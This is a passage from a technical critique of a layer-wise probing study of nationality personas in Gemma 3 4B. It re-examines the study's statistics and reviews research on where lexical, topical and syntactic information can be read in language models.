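Here $n$ is the number of observations, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of rows and columns in the table. V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). With two nationalities the minimum is 1, so V is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$.

For lexical domain at layer 10, the study gives a chi-square of 19.13 from 1,411 windows:

$$V = \sqrt{19.13/1411} = \sqrt{0.01356} \approx 0.116,$$

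which matches the published value. The percentages behind it are 9.6% and 3.7%, presumably the shares of British and Chinese windows with vocabulary typical of the British personas. If the windows divided evenly between the nationalities, that is about 68 against 26. An association of this size is small.

The published values for each layer don't show the order that Jackson and colleagues claim, with vocabulary before syntax and style:

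| Measure | Highest | Also high |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier structure (V) | layer 2: 0.143 | layer 30: 0.133 |
| Lexical domain (V) | layer 10: 0.116 | layer 24: 0.089 |
| Word class (V) | layer 10: 0.216 | layer 18: 0.167 |
| Gap between British and Chinese token scores | layer 10: 0.290 | layer 18: 0.200 |
| Accuracy of the centroid probe | layer 18: 0.968 | not given |

Modifier structure has its highest value at layer 2, while lexical domain and word class both have theirs at layer 10. The second-highest values are at layer 18 for word class, layer 24 for lexical domain and layer 30 for modifier structure. Vocabulary isn't first in either case. The results include no values by layer for hedging, boosting or the passive, so they can't show that style comes later.

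Two results come later than layer 10. The centroid probe peaks at layer 18. Jackson and colleagues say that vocabulary peaks before the "main structural nationality signal", and they may be referring to this later peak. But the probe can use anything that separates the personas, including vocabulary and the label in the prompt, so its peak doesn't measure structure.

The evidence for the second peak in modifier structure, at layer 30, is weak. V is never negative, and chance alone makes it larger when a feature has more categories. With two nationalities and $k$ categories, chi-square averages about $k-1$ when there is no real difference, so V is roughly $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$. For lexical domain at layer 10, with two categories, that is 0.027, far below the observed 0.116. Modifier structure seems to have had eight categories, judging from another p-value in the study, so chance alone would give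 a V of about 0.08 at layer 30, compared with the observed 0.133. The observed V implies a chi-square of about 19 and a p-value of about 0.008, which rises to about 0.05 when multiplied by six to correct for the six layers tested. The early peak at layer 2 is better supported, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0006.

Measuring only some layers is another source of error. No layers were measured between 2 and 10 or between 10 and 18, so a peak that appears at layer 10 could be anywhere from layer 3 to layer 17.

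Even a clean ordering would not establish the first two premises of the argument about interventions, because the study never probed the hidden states for vocabulary or syntax. Stanza labelled the finished text, so the labels are the same at every layer and only the selection of positions changes. A high V for vocabulary at layer 10 therefore means that the words at the positions picked by that layer's *nationality* probe differ between the personas. It doesn't mean that the model represents vocabulary there.

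### How selection can create a difference

The researchers used a nationality probe to choose the tokens and then tested those tokens for differences between nationalities. Selecting tokens this way can produce a difference where the full texts have none.

A linear probe adds up contributions from the hidden state. Suppose that the copied label contributes +2 in British texts and −2 in Chinese ones, that each word adds a contribution of its own, and that only scores beyond ±2.5 count as high. Both words in this invented example are equally common in the two sets of texts:

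| Word | Word's contribution | Score in a British text | Score in a Chinese text | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| international | −1 | +1 | −3 | only when Chinese |
| supervisory | +1 | +3 | −1 | only when British |

Among the selected tokens, "international" looks exclusive to the Chinese persona and "supervisory" to the British one. A grammatical pattern could also look exclusive to one persona if the probe gave weight to whether a word comes before or after a noun.

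The contribution of −1 may arise because the model connects internationalisation with Chinese academics, so that the hidden state for "international" points slightly in the Chinese direction. That would be a stereotype inside the model, which is close to what Jackson and colleagues claim. Alternatively, the probe may have picked up a coincidence in a small set of training texts. Jackson and colleagues' shuffled-label control can't distinguish these explanations, because it tested only the centroid probe at layer 18, not the selection of tokens. Repeating the whole procedure with the arbitrary candidate numbers would show how much difference selection alone can create.

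In one of the datasets, all five differences went in the predicted direction. If selection had only amplified coincidences, they should have gone in either direction. The predictions aren't independent, since a token classed as a modifier before its head can't also count as one after it, but the result is still some evidence of a real association in the model.

### Many tokens from few texts

Chi-square tests assume that observations are independent. The 6,961 windows come from 270 texts, or about 26 per text, and windows from the same text share a topic, a persona and often vocabulary. The same word can also enter the dataset up to six times, once for each sampled layer. If a single "may" scores highly at four layers, it counts as four hedges.

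A standard correction divides chi-square by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of observations per text and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations from the same text. The study doesn't report $\rho$, but even a modest 0.05 would give

$$1 + (25.8 - 1) \times 0.05 = 2.24.$$

The p-value would rise from 0.011 to about 0.09 for hedging, from 0.007 to 0.07 for boosting, and from 0.011 to 0.09 for the passive. The stance differences would no longer be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. The differences in modifiers before the head (with a p-value of about 0.0001) and in domain vocabulary at layer 10 would remain clearly significant.

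Selection also left the personas unevenly represented. Each persona wrote 45 texts, but 2,177 of the windows come from Chinese students and only 168 from British postdocs in Chinese-medium instruction. Among postdocs, 90% of the British windows come from English-medium personas and 76% of the Chinese windows from Chinese-medium ones. Differences between nationalities may therefore largely reflect the medium of instruction.

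Jackson and colleagues checked whether medium and role explain the nationality effect and concluded that they don't. Medium made no significant difference to phrase type among British postdocs (V = 0.075) or Chinese ones (V = 0.064). But both values are slightly larger than the overall effect of nationality on phrase type (V = 0.063), which they treat as real and which reached significance because it was tested on 6,961 windows instead of about 1,500. Nationality made no significant difference among English-medium postdocs (V = 0.069). It did among Chinese-medium postdocs (V = 0.161), but that result depends on the 168 British windows, and they advise caution about it. The check on role is more convincing, because it used all the windows and role had almost no effect (V = 0.019 for phrase type and 0.024 for modifier structure).

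### Whole sentences and "culturally hollow writing"

For the baseline, the researchers annotated 1,734 sentences from the complete texts. British and Chinese sentences did not differ significantly in phrase type, word class or type of predicate, with V between 0.008 and 0.044. They did not differ significantly in stance either. Hedges appeared in 6.6% of British sentences and 8.3% of Chinese ones, whereas at the selected positions they were more common in the British sentences. Boosters appeared in 7.4% of both, and the passive appeared in 15.4% of British sentences and 14.1% of Chinese ones.

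Jackson and colleagues regard this contrast as central. They argue that the model carries differences between the personas internally but does not show them in its output. They connect this with what they call culturally hollow writing, which is fluent and suits its genre but has little cultural depth or social grounding. One of their examples is earlier work in which ChatGPT wrote plausible answers about Hausa culture and emotion but missed culturally grounded judgements.

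The null result covers less than "the full surface text". For grammar, the researchers annotated only the root of each sentence, usually its main verb. A root depends on no other word, so it can't be a modifier before a noun, and the test could not detect this clearest grammatical difference from the selected positions. The results for whole sentences also don't include domain vocabulary. The only test of vocabulary in the complete texts was the classifier that scored 0.371, and its errors probably came from the templates. The Chinese texts may well use "international" more often than the British ones, or spell words differently.

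If the British and Chinese outputs really are the same, it is hard to see how the hidden differences would reach a student, who sees only the text, though Jackson and colleagues warn that students may absorb cultural assumptions that they can't detect by reading. The text could still follow one culture's conventions, such as those of British or American academic writing, whatever the persona. Finding out would require a comparison with human writing, which the paper recommends. Nobody judged the cultural depth of the 270 texts either, so calling them hollow is an interpretation.

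The paper acknowledges that probing shows what is recoverable, not what the model uses, and that the study did no patching or removal of information. The study used only texts from the model itself and one kind of linear probe, and Stanza still makes errors after the audit. The weak transfer from base to theory also suggests that the signal depends partly on the kind of prompt. The paper proposes repeating the study with technical prompts and other models. These admissions are fair, but they make the conclusion about vocabulary-level interventions stand out, because it predicts the result of an experiment that nobody had run.

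### Comparison with human writers

The predictions about grammar and hedging came partly from research on human writing, including Hinkel's *Second Language Writers' Text* (2002), which compares 68 features in university essays written by native English speakers and advanced second-language writers in response to six prompts. A 2004 review with the same title notes that the book is not about contrastive rhetoric, the study of how writing conventions differ between cultures. Some of the differences between the two groups may come from writing in a second language. *Differences in Hedging in L1 and L2 English Essays Across Two Genres* (Brooke, 2016) cites research in which second-language writers used a narrower and less sophisticated range of hedges. Gemma is not a second-language writer, even when it writes as a Chinese academic, so there is no strong reason to expect the same differences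 from it.

The result for hedges at the selected positions agrees with research on published articles. *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles* (Hu and Cao, 2011) examined 649 abstracts from eight journals and found markedly more hedges in English-medium journals than in Chinese-medium ones. Cao's earlier thesis, *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of academic articles*, included abstracts by Chinese applied linguists in both English and Chinese. In both languages, these linguists took a more committed and authoritative stance than international authors, so the language they wrote in doesn't fully explain the difference.

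Jackson and colleagues cite Hu and Cao's finding of more boosters in Chinese-medium abstracts, but in Gemma the British positions had more boosters as well as more hedges. They suggest that the model associates British academics with a more heavily managed style in general, instead of reproducing the human pattern.

But the human evidence is weaker for boosters than for hedges. The summary of Hu and Cao's results mentions a booster difference only between empirical and non-empirical articles. *Interactional metadiscourse in translated and non-translated medical research article abstracts* (Liu, Yin and Cheung, 2024) compared 1,000 abstracts from leading English-language medical journals with 1,000 English translations of abstracts from Chinese journals. Hedges averaged 10.15 per 1,000 words in the English-language journals and 5.59 in the translations, while boosters averaged 8.07 and 10.17.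 These averages give short and long abstracts equal weight. Dividing total boosters by total words gives 6.6 and 6.0 per 1,000, which reverses the order, while hedges still show a similar gap (9.2 and 4.7). The word "significantly", which is often used to report statistics, also makes up 72% of the boosters in the translations. Gemma's booster result therefore conflicts with a human finding that depends on how researchers count, and the correction for repeated tokens suggests that Gemma's result may not be reliable either.

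Human texts also differ across many linguistic features taken together. Cao and Xiao (2013), in *A multi-dimensional contrastive study of English abstracts by native and non-native writers*, compared English abstracts by native English and native Chinese writers in twelve disciplines. They reduced 163 linguistic features to 47, grouped these into seven dimensions, and found significant differences between the two groups of writers on five. Applying the same method to Gemma's 270 texts would test many more features than sentence roots and four markers of stance.

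## Where word identity and topic can be read

The Gemma results don't show vocabulary peaking before grammar, but premise 1 could still be true of language models in general. Testing it is complicated because "lexical" has at least three meanings in this research. It can refer to word identity (which word occupies a position), to properties a word has in most contexts (such as how common it is or how pleasant people find it), or to the topic or domain of a whole passage, which many words reveal together. Premise 1 concerns lexical domain, so early peaks for word identity support it only if domain follows the same pattern across layers.

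### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani probed word identity in 25 models and six languages. The models ranged from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. They ran complete sentences through each model and saved the target word's hidden state at every layer. If the tokenizer had split the word into pieces, they used the state of the last piece. One probe predicted the word's base form, and another predicted its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The English data contained 54,816 words, with 7,848 base forms and eight kinds of inflection.

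In English, a linear probe's accuracy on base forms starts between about 0.8 and 1.0 in the bottom layer and then declines. The published tables give scores at five depths for 20 models. Accuracy is highest at the bottom in 16 of them and a quarter of the way up in the other four. The decline is steepest in encoders such as DeBERTa v3 Large, where accuracy drops from 0.914 to 0.309. In Llama 3.1 8B, it drops only from 0.864 to 0.749. Accuracy on inflection stays between 0.897 and 0.982 at every listed depth in every model.

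The accuracy scores show that word identity appears early and grammatical form is readable in every layer, which seems to favour premise 1. The selectivity scores show a different pattern, as in the table below for Gemma 2 2B, the closest relative of Gemma 3 4B in the study. The control scores, on random labels, are the difference between the other two rows.

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
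|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base form: accuracy | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Base form: control | 0.908 | 0.685 | 0.558 | 0.631 | 0.600 |
| Base form: selectivity | 0.036 | 0.132 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.128 |
| Inflection: accuracy | 0.936 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Inflection: control | 0.805 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.508 | 0.436 |
| Inflection: selectivity | 0.131 | 0.466 | 0.565 | 0.464 | 0.512 |

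Accuracy peaks at the bottom of the model for base form and a quarter of the way up for inflection. The order reverses for selectivity, which peaks halfway up for inflection and three quarters of the way up for base form. None of the 20 models has its highest base-form selectivity at the bottom. Selectivity never exceeds 0.19, and Li and Subramani describe the values as close to zero.

The small values may come partly from the control task, since recognising the written word helps a probe with both the real and the random labels. If so, the values should be lowest in languages where each base form has only one written form. In Qwen2.5 7B, a model tested in all six languages, five of them follow this pattern:

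| Language | Written forms per base form | Highest base-form selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.13 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.22 |

Turkish, with 3.1 forms per base form, doesn't fit the pattern because its values are near zero. However, its published figures conflict. Linear accuracy falls to 0.25 in the text, but no score in the table of linear scores is below 0.53.

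The near-zero selectivity matters for premise 1 because it means the high early accuracy is not evidence that related words have anything in common at that layer. The probe can tell thousands of written forms apart, but it does almost as well when their labels are random. A probe for lexical domain would have to treat "curriculum" and "classroom" alike. We should expect a probe to identify words near the input, since every token has its own embedding.

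The control scores also explain why selectivity for inflection peaks in the middle of the model. Accuracy on inflection hardly changes with depth, but the control score falls from 0.805 to 0.398 by the middle layers. Selectivity therefore rises mainly because individual words become harder to recognise. From the selectivity curve alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model computes inflection in those layers.

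### What happens to word identity in later layers

Linear accuracy can decline while much of the information remains in a form that a linear probe can't use. Halfway through the layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, a linear probe identifies base forms with 0.610 accuracy, while a probe with its own hidden layer reaches 0.901. The gap is much smaller in Gemma 2 2B (0.694 and 0.732).

Li and Subramani also probed the output of the attention blocks separately. In the middle layers, accuracy on base forms was about 0.2 to 0.4 for this output, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full hidden state. This fits the running-sum picture, since the full hidden state still includes the word's embedding. The decline also depends on training. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, accuracy on base forms was higher early in training than later, although selectivity rose during training.

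Even word identity isn't always easiest to read at the bottom of a model. In Russian, all four Qwen2.5 models score 0.315 on base forms there, whether they have 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. A quarter of the way up, they score between 0.89 and 0.96. The scores probably start low because the tokenizer splits many Russian words, and a final piece, like "-ing" in English, can belong to many different words. The early layers have to use attention to bring information from the other pieces to the last position before the word can be read there. In French and German, the same models' scores rise from about 0.5 to between 0.84 and 0.95.

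The study includes one intervention, on inflection. Li and Subramani calculated the average hidden state for each grammatical form and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. For example, they added the difference between "-ing" forms and past-tense forms to the hidden state of "jumped", then checked whether their linear probe classified the result as an "-ing" form. In most models the prediction flipped in 98% to 100% of cases at every depth. The exception was DeBERTa v3 Large, where the rate dropped suddenly about three quarters of the way up.

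But the experiment measured the probe's prediction, not the model's next word, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. A linear probe compares the scores of two classes, $w_a \cdot h$ and $w_b \cdot h$. Adding a vector $s$ to $h$ changes the difference between them by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot s$. Here $s$ points from the average of class $b$ towards the average of class $a$, and the probe has learned to separate those same classes, so the change should nearly always favour $a$. A large enough $s$ will then flip the prediction even if the model never uses that direction. The experiment shows that inflection lies along a few consistent directions, but not that these directions affect what the model writes. The study also did not steer base forms, so it offers no evidence that the model uses word identity mainly in early layers.

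According to the abstract, steering is also weaker in layers where a model compresses its hidden states, but the results in the body of the paper fit this poorly. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation between hidden states, yet the paper reports stable steering for most models. DeBERTa, the clear exception to stable steering, compresses gradually.

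### Frequency, emotion and other properties of words

Properties such as frequency and emotional tone group different words together, so they are closer to lexical domain than word identity is. Tikhomirova and Wulff probed 58 such properties in five encoders and five decoders, including Gemma 3 27B. Most of the values come from experiments in which people rated words or responded to them. These ratings and responses measure how pleasant or exciting a word is, how concrete it is, which senses and parts of the body people associate with it, its social or moral meaning, and how quickly people recognise it. Frequency and the variety of contexts a word appears in come from text collections.

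From a set of 9,966 English words, Tikhomirova and Wulff repeatedly drew random samples of 4,000 and trained linear probes to predict each property at each layer. They obtained the hidden states in three ways:

- from the word alone, with no context
- from the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- from the word in 50 sentences of ordinary web text, averaged

With the averaged sentences, the properties follow a broadly similar order across models. Frequency and other measures of usage have an earlier centre of mass than pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 properties by depth in each model and correlated the rankings between models. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs with the same architecture. All the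 models therefore share some of the order, but some pairs have only weakly similar rankings.

In every model, each property was most readable in a layer before the final one. In decoders, fewer than 1% of these most readable layers were in the last fifth of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the final layers reshape information for predicting tokens, which makes it harder to read with a linear probe. They stress that the information is not necessarily lost.

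How the hidden states were obtained changed the curves about as much as the choice of model did. Words without context gave sharper and later peaks. Context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and improved the score for every property, but it also flattened the curves, which stayed at 80% to 90% of their maximum through much of the network. The order of properties therefore mostly reflects modest shifts between broad plateaus. A property that seems to "emerge" late and at a definite layer in tests of isolated words might be readable in almost every layer when the same words are tested in sentences.

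These results support an early position for frequency, but Jackson and colleagues compared evaluative and sociocultural words. Of the 58 properties, the closest to those words are probably pleasantness and social or moral meaning, which both belong to the later group. If the personas' vocabulary behaves like these properties, its signal should appear later than the signal for frequency.

The match is only approximate. Many of the properties also overlap (common words tend to be familiar and learned early), so the study can't treat these properties as separate components of the model. It also has no measure of sentence structure, so it can't show whether any word property comes before syntax.

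### Why averaged embeddings already reveal the topic

The topic of a passage usually shows in its words, so a probe may not need any layers to detect it. Suppose a researcher averages the embeddings of all $n$ tokens in a text. If $f_v$ is the share of tokens that are word $v$, and $e_v$ is the embedding of that word, the average is

$$\bar{h}^0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^0 = \sum_v f_v\, e_v.$$

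The score of a linear probe on this average is then

$$w \cdot \bar{h}^0 + b = \sum_v f_v\,(w \cdot e_v) + b.$$

This is a weighted word count, in which each word $v$ has the fixed weight $w \cdot e_v$. If "patients" makes up 2% of a text and has a weight of 30, it adds 0.6 to the score for a medical topic, wherever it appears.

In Gemma 3 4B, the probe has only 2,560 adjustable numbers to determine the weights of all 262,144 tokens. The weights therefore can't all vary independently, and words with similar embeddings receive similar weights. This often helps. For example, a probe trained on texts containing "nurse" and "patients" may also respond to "physician", even if that word wasn't in them.

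Averaging over the positions in a passage gives a topic signal from the start, so the question is whether the layers improve it. A single position, by contrast, carries information about the rest of the passage only through attention. *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings* (Talebpour, Garcia Seco de Herrera and Jameel, 2023) grouped words by their attention weights in BERT and DistilBERT, and concluded that attention plays a key role in forming clusters of words that resemble topics.

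### Topic in the middle and later layers

In an early study, *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) compared averaged word vectors with a model's last layer. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and computing manuals. For each sentence, they averaged the last-layer hidden states of its tokens, then used a clustering program to group the averages without information about the sources. To measure purity, they labelled each cluster with its most common source and calculated the share of sentences that matched their cluster's label.

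With 15 clusters, BERT Base reached a purity of 88.4%. Averages of word2vec vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 73.4%. Vocabulary alone therefore provided most of the domain information, and context improved the result. Aharoni and Goldberg had first reduced both sets of vectors to their main directions of variation. With this step, GPT-2, which reads from left to right as Gemma does, scored 82.6%. Without it, GPT-2 scored only 41.5% and word2vec scored 76.3%, so GPT-2's advantage over word2vec depended on the reduction. The researchers tested only the last layer, and word2vec is a separate model, so the comparison can't show where in BERT or GPT-2 the improvement occurs.

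More recent work compares layers within one model. Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, used hidden states as input to a topic model, a program that finds groups of related words and describes each document as a mixture of them. They gave the small language model ERNIE-4.5-0.3B a document with a request for a one-word label of its theme, and took the hidden state at the last position. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 18,846 messages from 20 discussion groups, purity was 0.501 with states from layer 6, 0.512 with layer 12 and 0.520 with the final layer. (Their version of purity matches each discussion group to the topic that fits it best, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for BERT.)

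The improvement is small, and the design favours the final layer. The topic model learned to reproduce ERNIE's probabilities for the theme word, which ERNIE computes directly from the final hidden state. Vectors from a separate text encoder gave 0.513, about the same as layer 12. The test also left out the embeddings and the earliest layers. Its depth labels are inconsistent, placing layer 6 in the middle of the model and layer 12 at three quarters. The result shows that topic is still readable at the end of this model, but it doesn't show where topic first becomes readable.

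*Steering Without Breaking* offers a clearer case of a late peak. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Linear probes for topic and for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) gave these peaks:

| Model | Layers | Sentiment peak | Topic peak |
|---|---|---|---|
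| MDLM | 12 | layer 8 (84.7%) | layer 11 (79.1%) |
| Dream | 28 | layer 17 (98.2%) | layer 23 (95.3%) |
| LLaDA | 32 | layer 23 (98.1%) | layer 28 (95.7%) |

The paper argues that topic peaks later because it depends on many tokens across a text and needs deeper processing. Topic might also peak later because it is harder to classify, since it has the lower accuracy in all three models. The exact peaks are also uncertain. For example, Dream's accuracy on sentiment is 98.2% at layer 17 and 98.0% at layer 23. But neither objection would make topic an early signal.

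*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models for 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. The best layer was on average about 60% of the way through the model, and intermediate layers outperformed the final one in every model. This suggests that labels for whole texts tend to be easiest to read somewhat past the middle, but the average covers many kinds of label, so it doesn't show where topic in particular is easiest to read. Jackson and colleagues' peak for domain vocabulary is much earlier, at layer 10 of 34, or about 29% of the way through.

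### "Globalization" as a token, a topic cue and a marker of register

One of the words typical of the Chinese personas was "globalization". It is a particular written word, and it suggests a topic. As a long abstract noun, it also suggests a formal register. Take the sentence "Globalization has reshaped engineering education" and compare it with three others:

| Sentence | Same word | Same topic | Same register |
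|---|---|---|---|
| My brother blames globalization for everything. | yes | partly | no |
| Trade and migration across borders have reshaped engineering education. | no | yes | yes |
| Crystallization has reduced the strength of the alloy. | no | no | yes |

A probe can't separate these functions if each word in its data always has the same labels. If "globalization" is always labeled sociocultural and formal, and "kids" is always labeled general and informal, the embedding determines every label, so probes for word identity, domain and register could all score highly at layer 0. A "lexical-domain signal" found this way would not show that the model represents domains. A test would need sentences like those in the table, where the same word occurs in different registers and the same topic occurs without its usual words.

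Real texts rarely separate topic from register so neatly. The domains that Aharoni and Goldberg studied were partly topics and partly ways of writing, as the sentences placed in the wrong cluster show. A subtitle mentioning "the virus" was grouped with the medical documents, and one about a "high priest of the boars" was grouped with the Koran. In these cases a word or two seems to have outweighed the source. Other errors reflected conversational style. Of 372 sentences wrongly grouped with the subtitles, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences.

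The evidence supports a version of premise 1 about word identity, but not the premise's actual claim that lexical domain peaks early. A linear probe can usually identify the written word most accurately near the input, at least when the tokenizer keeps the word whole. There is weaker evidence that word frequency also appears early. Averaged embeddings reveal much of a text's topic before the first layer, but comparisons between layers found the best topic scores in later ones. A probe that assigns domains to single words might still peak early, because it could succeed by recognising the words, and its peak would then reflect word identity.

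## Where grammatical structure can be read

Premise 2 places signals of syntax and style in later layers, but syntax covers very different kinds of information. The word itself often shows whether it is a noun, while the link between a verb and a subject six words earlier depends on much of the sentence. Whether a word is a noun could therefore be readable in much earlier layers than which subject a verb belongs to.

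### The BERT pipeline

Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled word classes, the next worked out the sentence structure, and later ones dealt with meaning. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. For each task, they trained a series of probes. The first probe received only layer 0, the next a weighted mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack, so each probe showed what one more layer added. If $S(\ell)$ is the score with layers 0 to $\ell$, the expected layer is

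$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,[S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)]}{S(L) - S(0)}.$$

This is an average of the layer numbers, each weighted by its share of the total improvement. In a hypothetical model with four layers, it works like this:

| Layers the probe can use | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Who did what to whom | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2.9 |

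Tenney and colleagues found that word classes appear first in BERT's layers, followed by sentence structure, names of people and places, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). De Vries and colleagues summarise the early research on BERT similarly, with surface features in the lower layers, syntax mostly in the middle and meaning higher up.

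This order is hard to reconcile with Jackson and colleagues' argument, because it puts syntax before meaning. "Curriculum" and "classroom" belong to the same lexical domain because of what they mean, so if BERT's order held in Gemma, a signal of lexical domain should come after syntax. Premises 1 and 2 together imply the reverse. BERT's order supports the premises only if lexical domain counts as a surface feature, like the identity of a word.

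A low expected layer means that later layers add little to the score. It doesn't show where the signal is strongest, because each probe in the series can still use all the lower layers. The score therefore normally rises and then levels off. In the table, word class has an expected layer of 1.3, but a probe on layer 4 alone might do just as well as one on layer 2. The measure also excludes what a probe can already read from the embeddings, which accounts for most of the word-class score here.

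De Vries and colleagues later ran four tasks on six datasets with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. Both models roughly followed the pipeline, but the most informative layers were earlier in the multilingual model, whatever the task. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) designed a probe that also takes account of a token's position, the stage of training and the random seed. They found stronger patterns than the one linked to layer depth, and doubted that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

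### How to keep word meaning out of a syntax test

A syntax probe can succeed just by recognising words. If "students" and "skills" often appear together in its training data, it may link them without any information about the sentence's grammar. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this.

One method is to replace the content words with nonsense, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". *Derivational Probing* (2025) recommends this and credits it to Maudslay and Cotterell. "The development of students' skills" might become "the drispment of plinders' morks", where "of" and the endings still show the structure. A low score on such phrases would be hard to interpret, though, because tokenizers split invented words into unusual pieces, and the model may do badly because the input is strange.

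Another way is to keep real words and match the sequence of word classes, or template. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same template but little else in common. Researchers can also use minimal pairs, which can differ by only one word but have different structures. "John told Mary to leave" means that Mary should leave, while "John promised Mary to leave" means that John will. A probe could still learn what follows from "told" and "promised" individually, so researchers can test it on verbs that were not in its training data.

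### Shared templates and shared meanings

The template pair about the traveler and the fox comes from Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and repeated the tests on Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each of their 2,098 sentences had six to ten words and followed one of 96 templates. Each sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same template but an unrelated meaning, and most also had a paraphrase with a different structure.

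To compare sentences with their twins, the researchers looked at which sentences were neighbours. If two sentences have similar hidden states, their twins should too, provided that the hidden states reflect the template. Let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of sentence $j$ when all the sentences in set $A$ are ordered by distance from sentence $i$, and let $r^B_{ij}$ be the rank for the corresponding twins. For $N$ sentences,

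$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right).$$

For each sentence, the first sum uses the rank in $B$ of that sentence's nearest neighbour in $A$. The second does the reverse. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is almost exactly 1.

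When the last six tokens of each sentence were kept in order, syntax twins had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. The curve for syntax was much the same in all three models. The curve for meaning differed in Gemma 3 12B, where it peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point. Acevedo and colleagues see their results as partial support for an emerging consensus that large language models process syntax before meaning. That consensus is based on probing studies, including one by Li and Subramani.

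Averaging the tokens removes much of the information about word order, so the similarity of syntax twins fell, though it stayed above 0.4, while the similarity of paraphrases rose. Jackson and colleagues' main probe used averages over whole texts, which also favour meaning over structure. This is another reason not to treat the probe's peak at layer 18 as structural.

Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the hidden states of sentences that share a template, so that their different meanings partly cancel out. They then removed from each sentence's vector $x$ its component along this average, $s$:

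$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot s}{|s|^2}\,s.$$

In Gemma 3 12B, a probe identified the template with 0.86 accuracy at its best layer. After the researchers removed the average of the correct template, the probe's best accuracy was 0.01. Removing a similar average for meaning, made from translations into six languages, left it at 0.86. However, the method itself causes part of the drop, because the researchers calculated the correct template's average from the probe's training sentences, and a linear probe relies heavily on that direction to choose the correct answer. The result shows that template and meaning lie along largely different directions, but not that all the syntactic information is gone.

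A template also captures only part of a sentence's syntax. As Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge, sentences with different structures can share a template. In "She opened the box with a knife", the last three words describe the opening, while in "She opened the box with a lid" they describe the box. The test would also treat "students' communication skill development" and "students' skill development communication" as the same. Embeddings reveal the usual part of speech of most words, so sentences with the same template could be similar before any layer has combined their words.

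### Phrases, clauses and the order of construction

Structural probes test how words connect. In "The concert caused a major stir", "caused" is the main verb, "concert" and "stir" attach to it, and the other words attach to one of those two nouns. Going from "The" to "major" takes four steps: "concert", "caused", "stir" and "major". A structural probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance between two transformed hidden states,

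$$d(i,j) = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert,$$

is close to the number of steps between the words. Connecting the words by the shortest total distance then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of links that are correct.

*Derivational Probing* combines this probe with the expected layer, which it calculates separately for small phrases, such as "a major stir", and for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. It uses 50,000 single-clause sentences. In both versions of BERT, the main verb's links had a later expected layer than the small phrases in all four sentence types tested. In both versions of GPT-2, the two kinds of structure developed at about the same depth.

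The difference matters because GPT-2, like Gemma, processes text only from left to right. When it processes "concert", the word "caused" is still to come, so no layer can add the link between them to the state of "concert". Building phrases first and clauses later may therefore be specific to BERT, or to encoders, and the GPT-2 results give no reason to expect it in Gemma.

The paper also links the timing to errors. It uses sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", in which the singular "architect" could lead the model to prefer "avoids". In BERT-base, the main verb's links formed in earlier layers when the model got the sentence wrong than when it got it right. In BERT-large, they formed in later layers. *Derivational Probing* infers that this step has a best range of layers, but the evidence is weak because the two models made only 16 and 17 errors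 in 1,000 sentences.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used structural probes on 13 models that read from left to right, including Gemma 3 4B. Their questions came in sets of three:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

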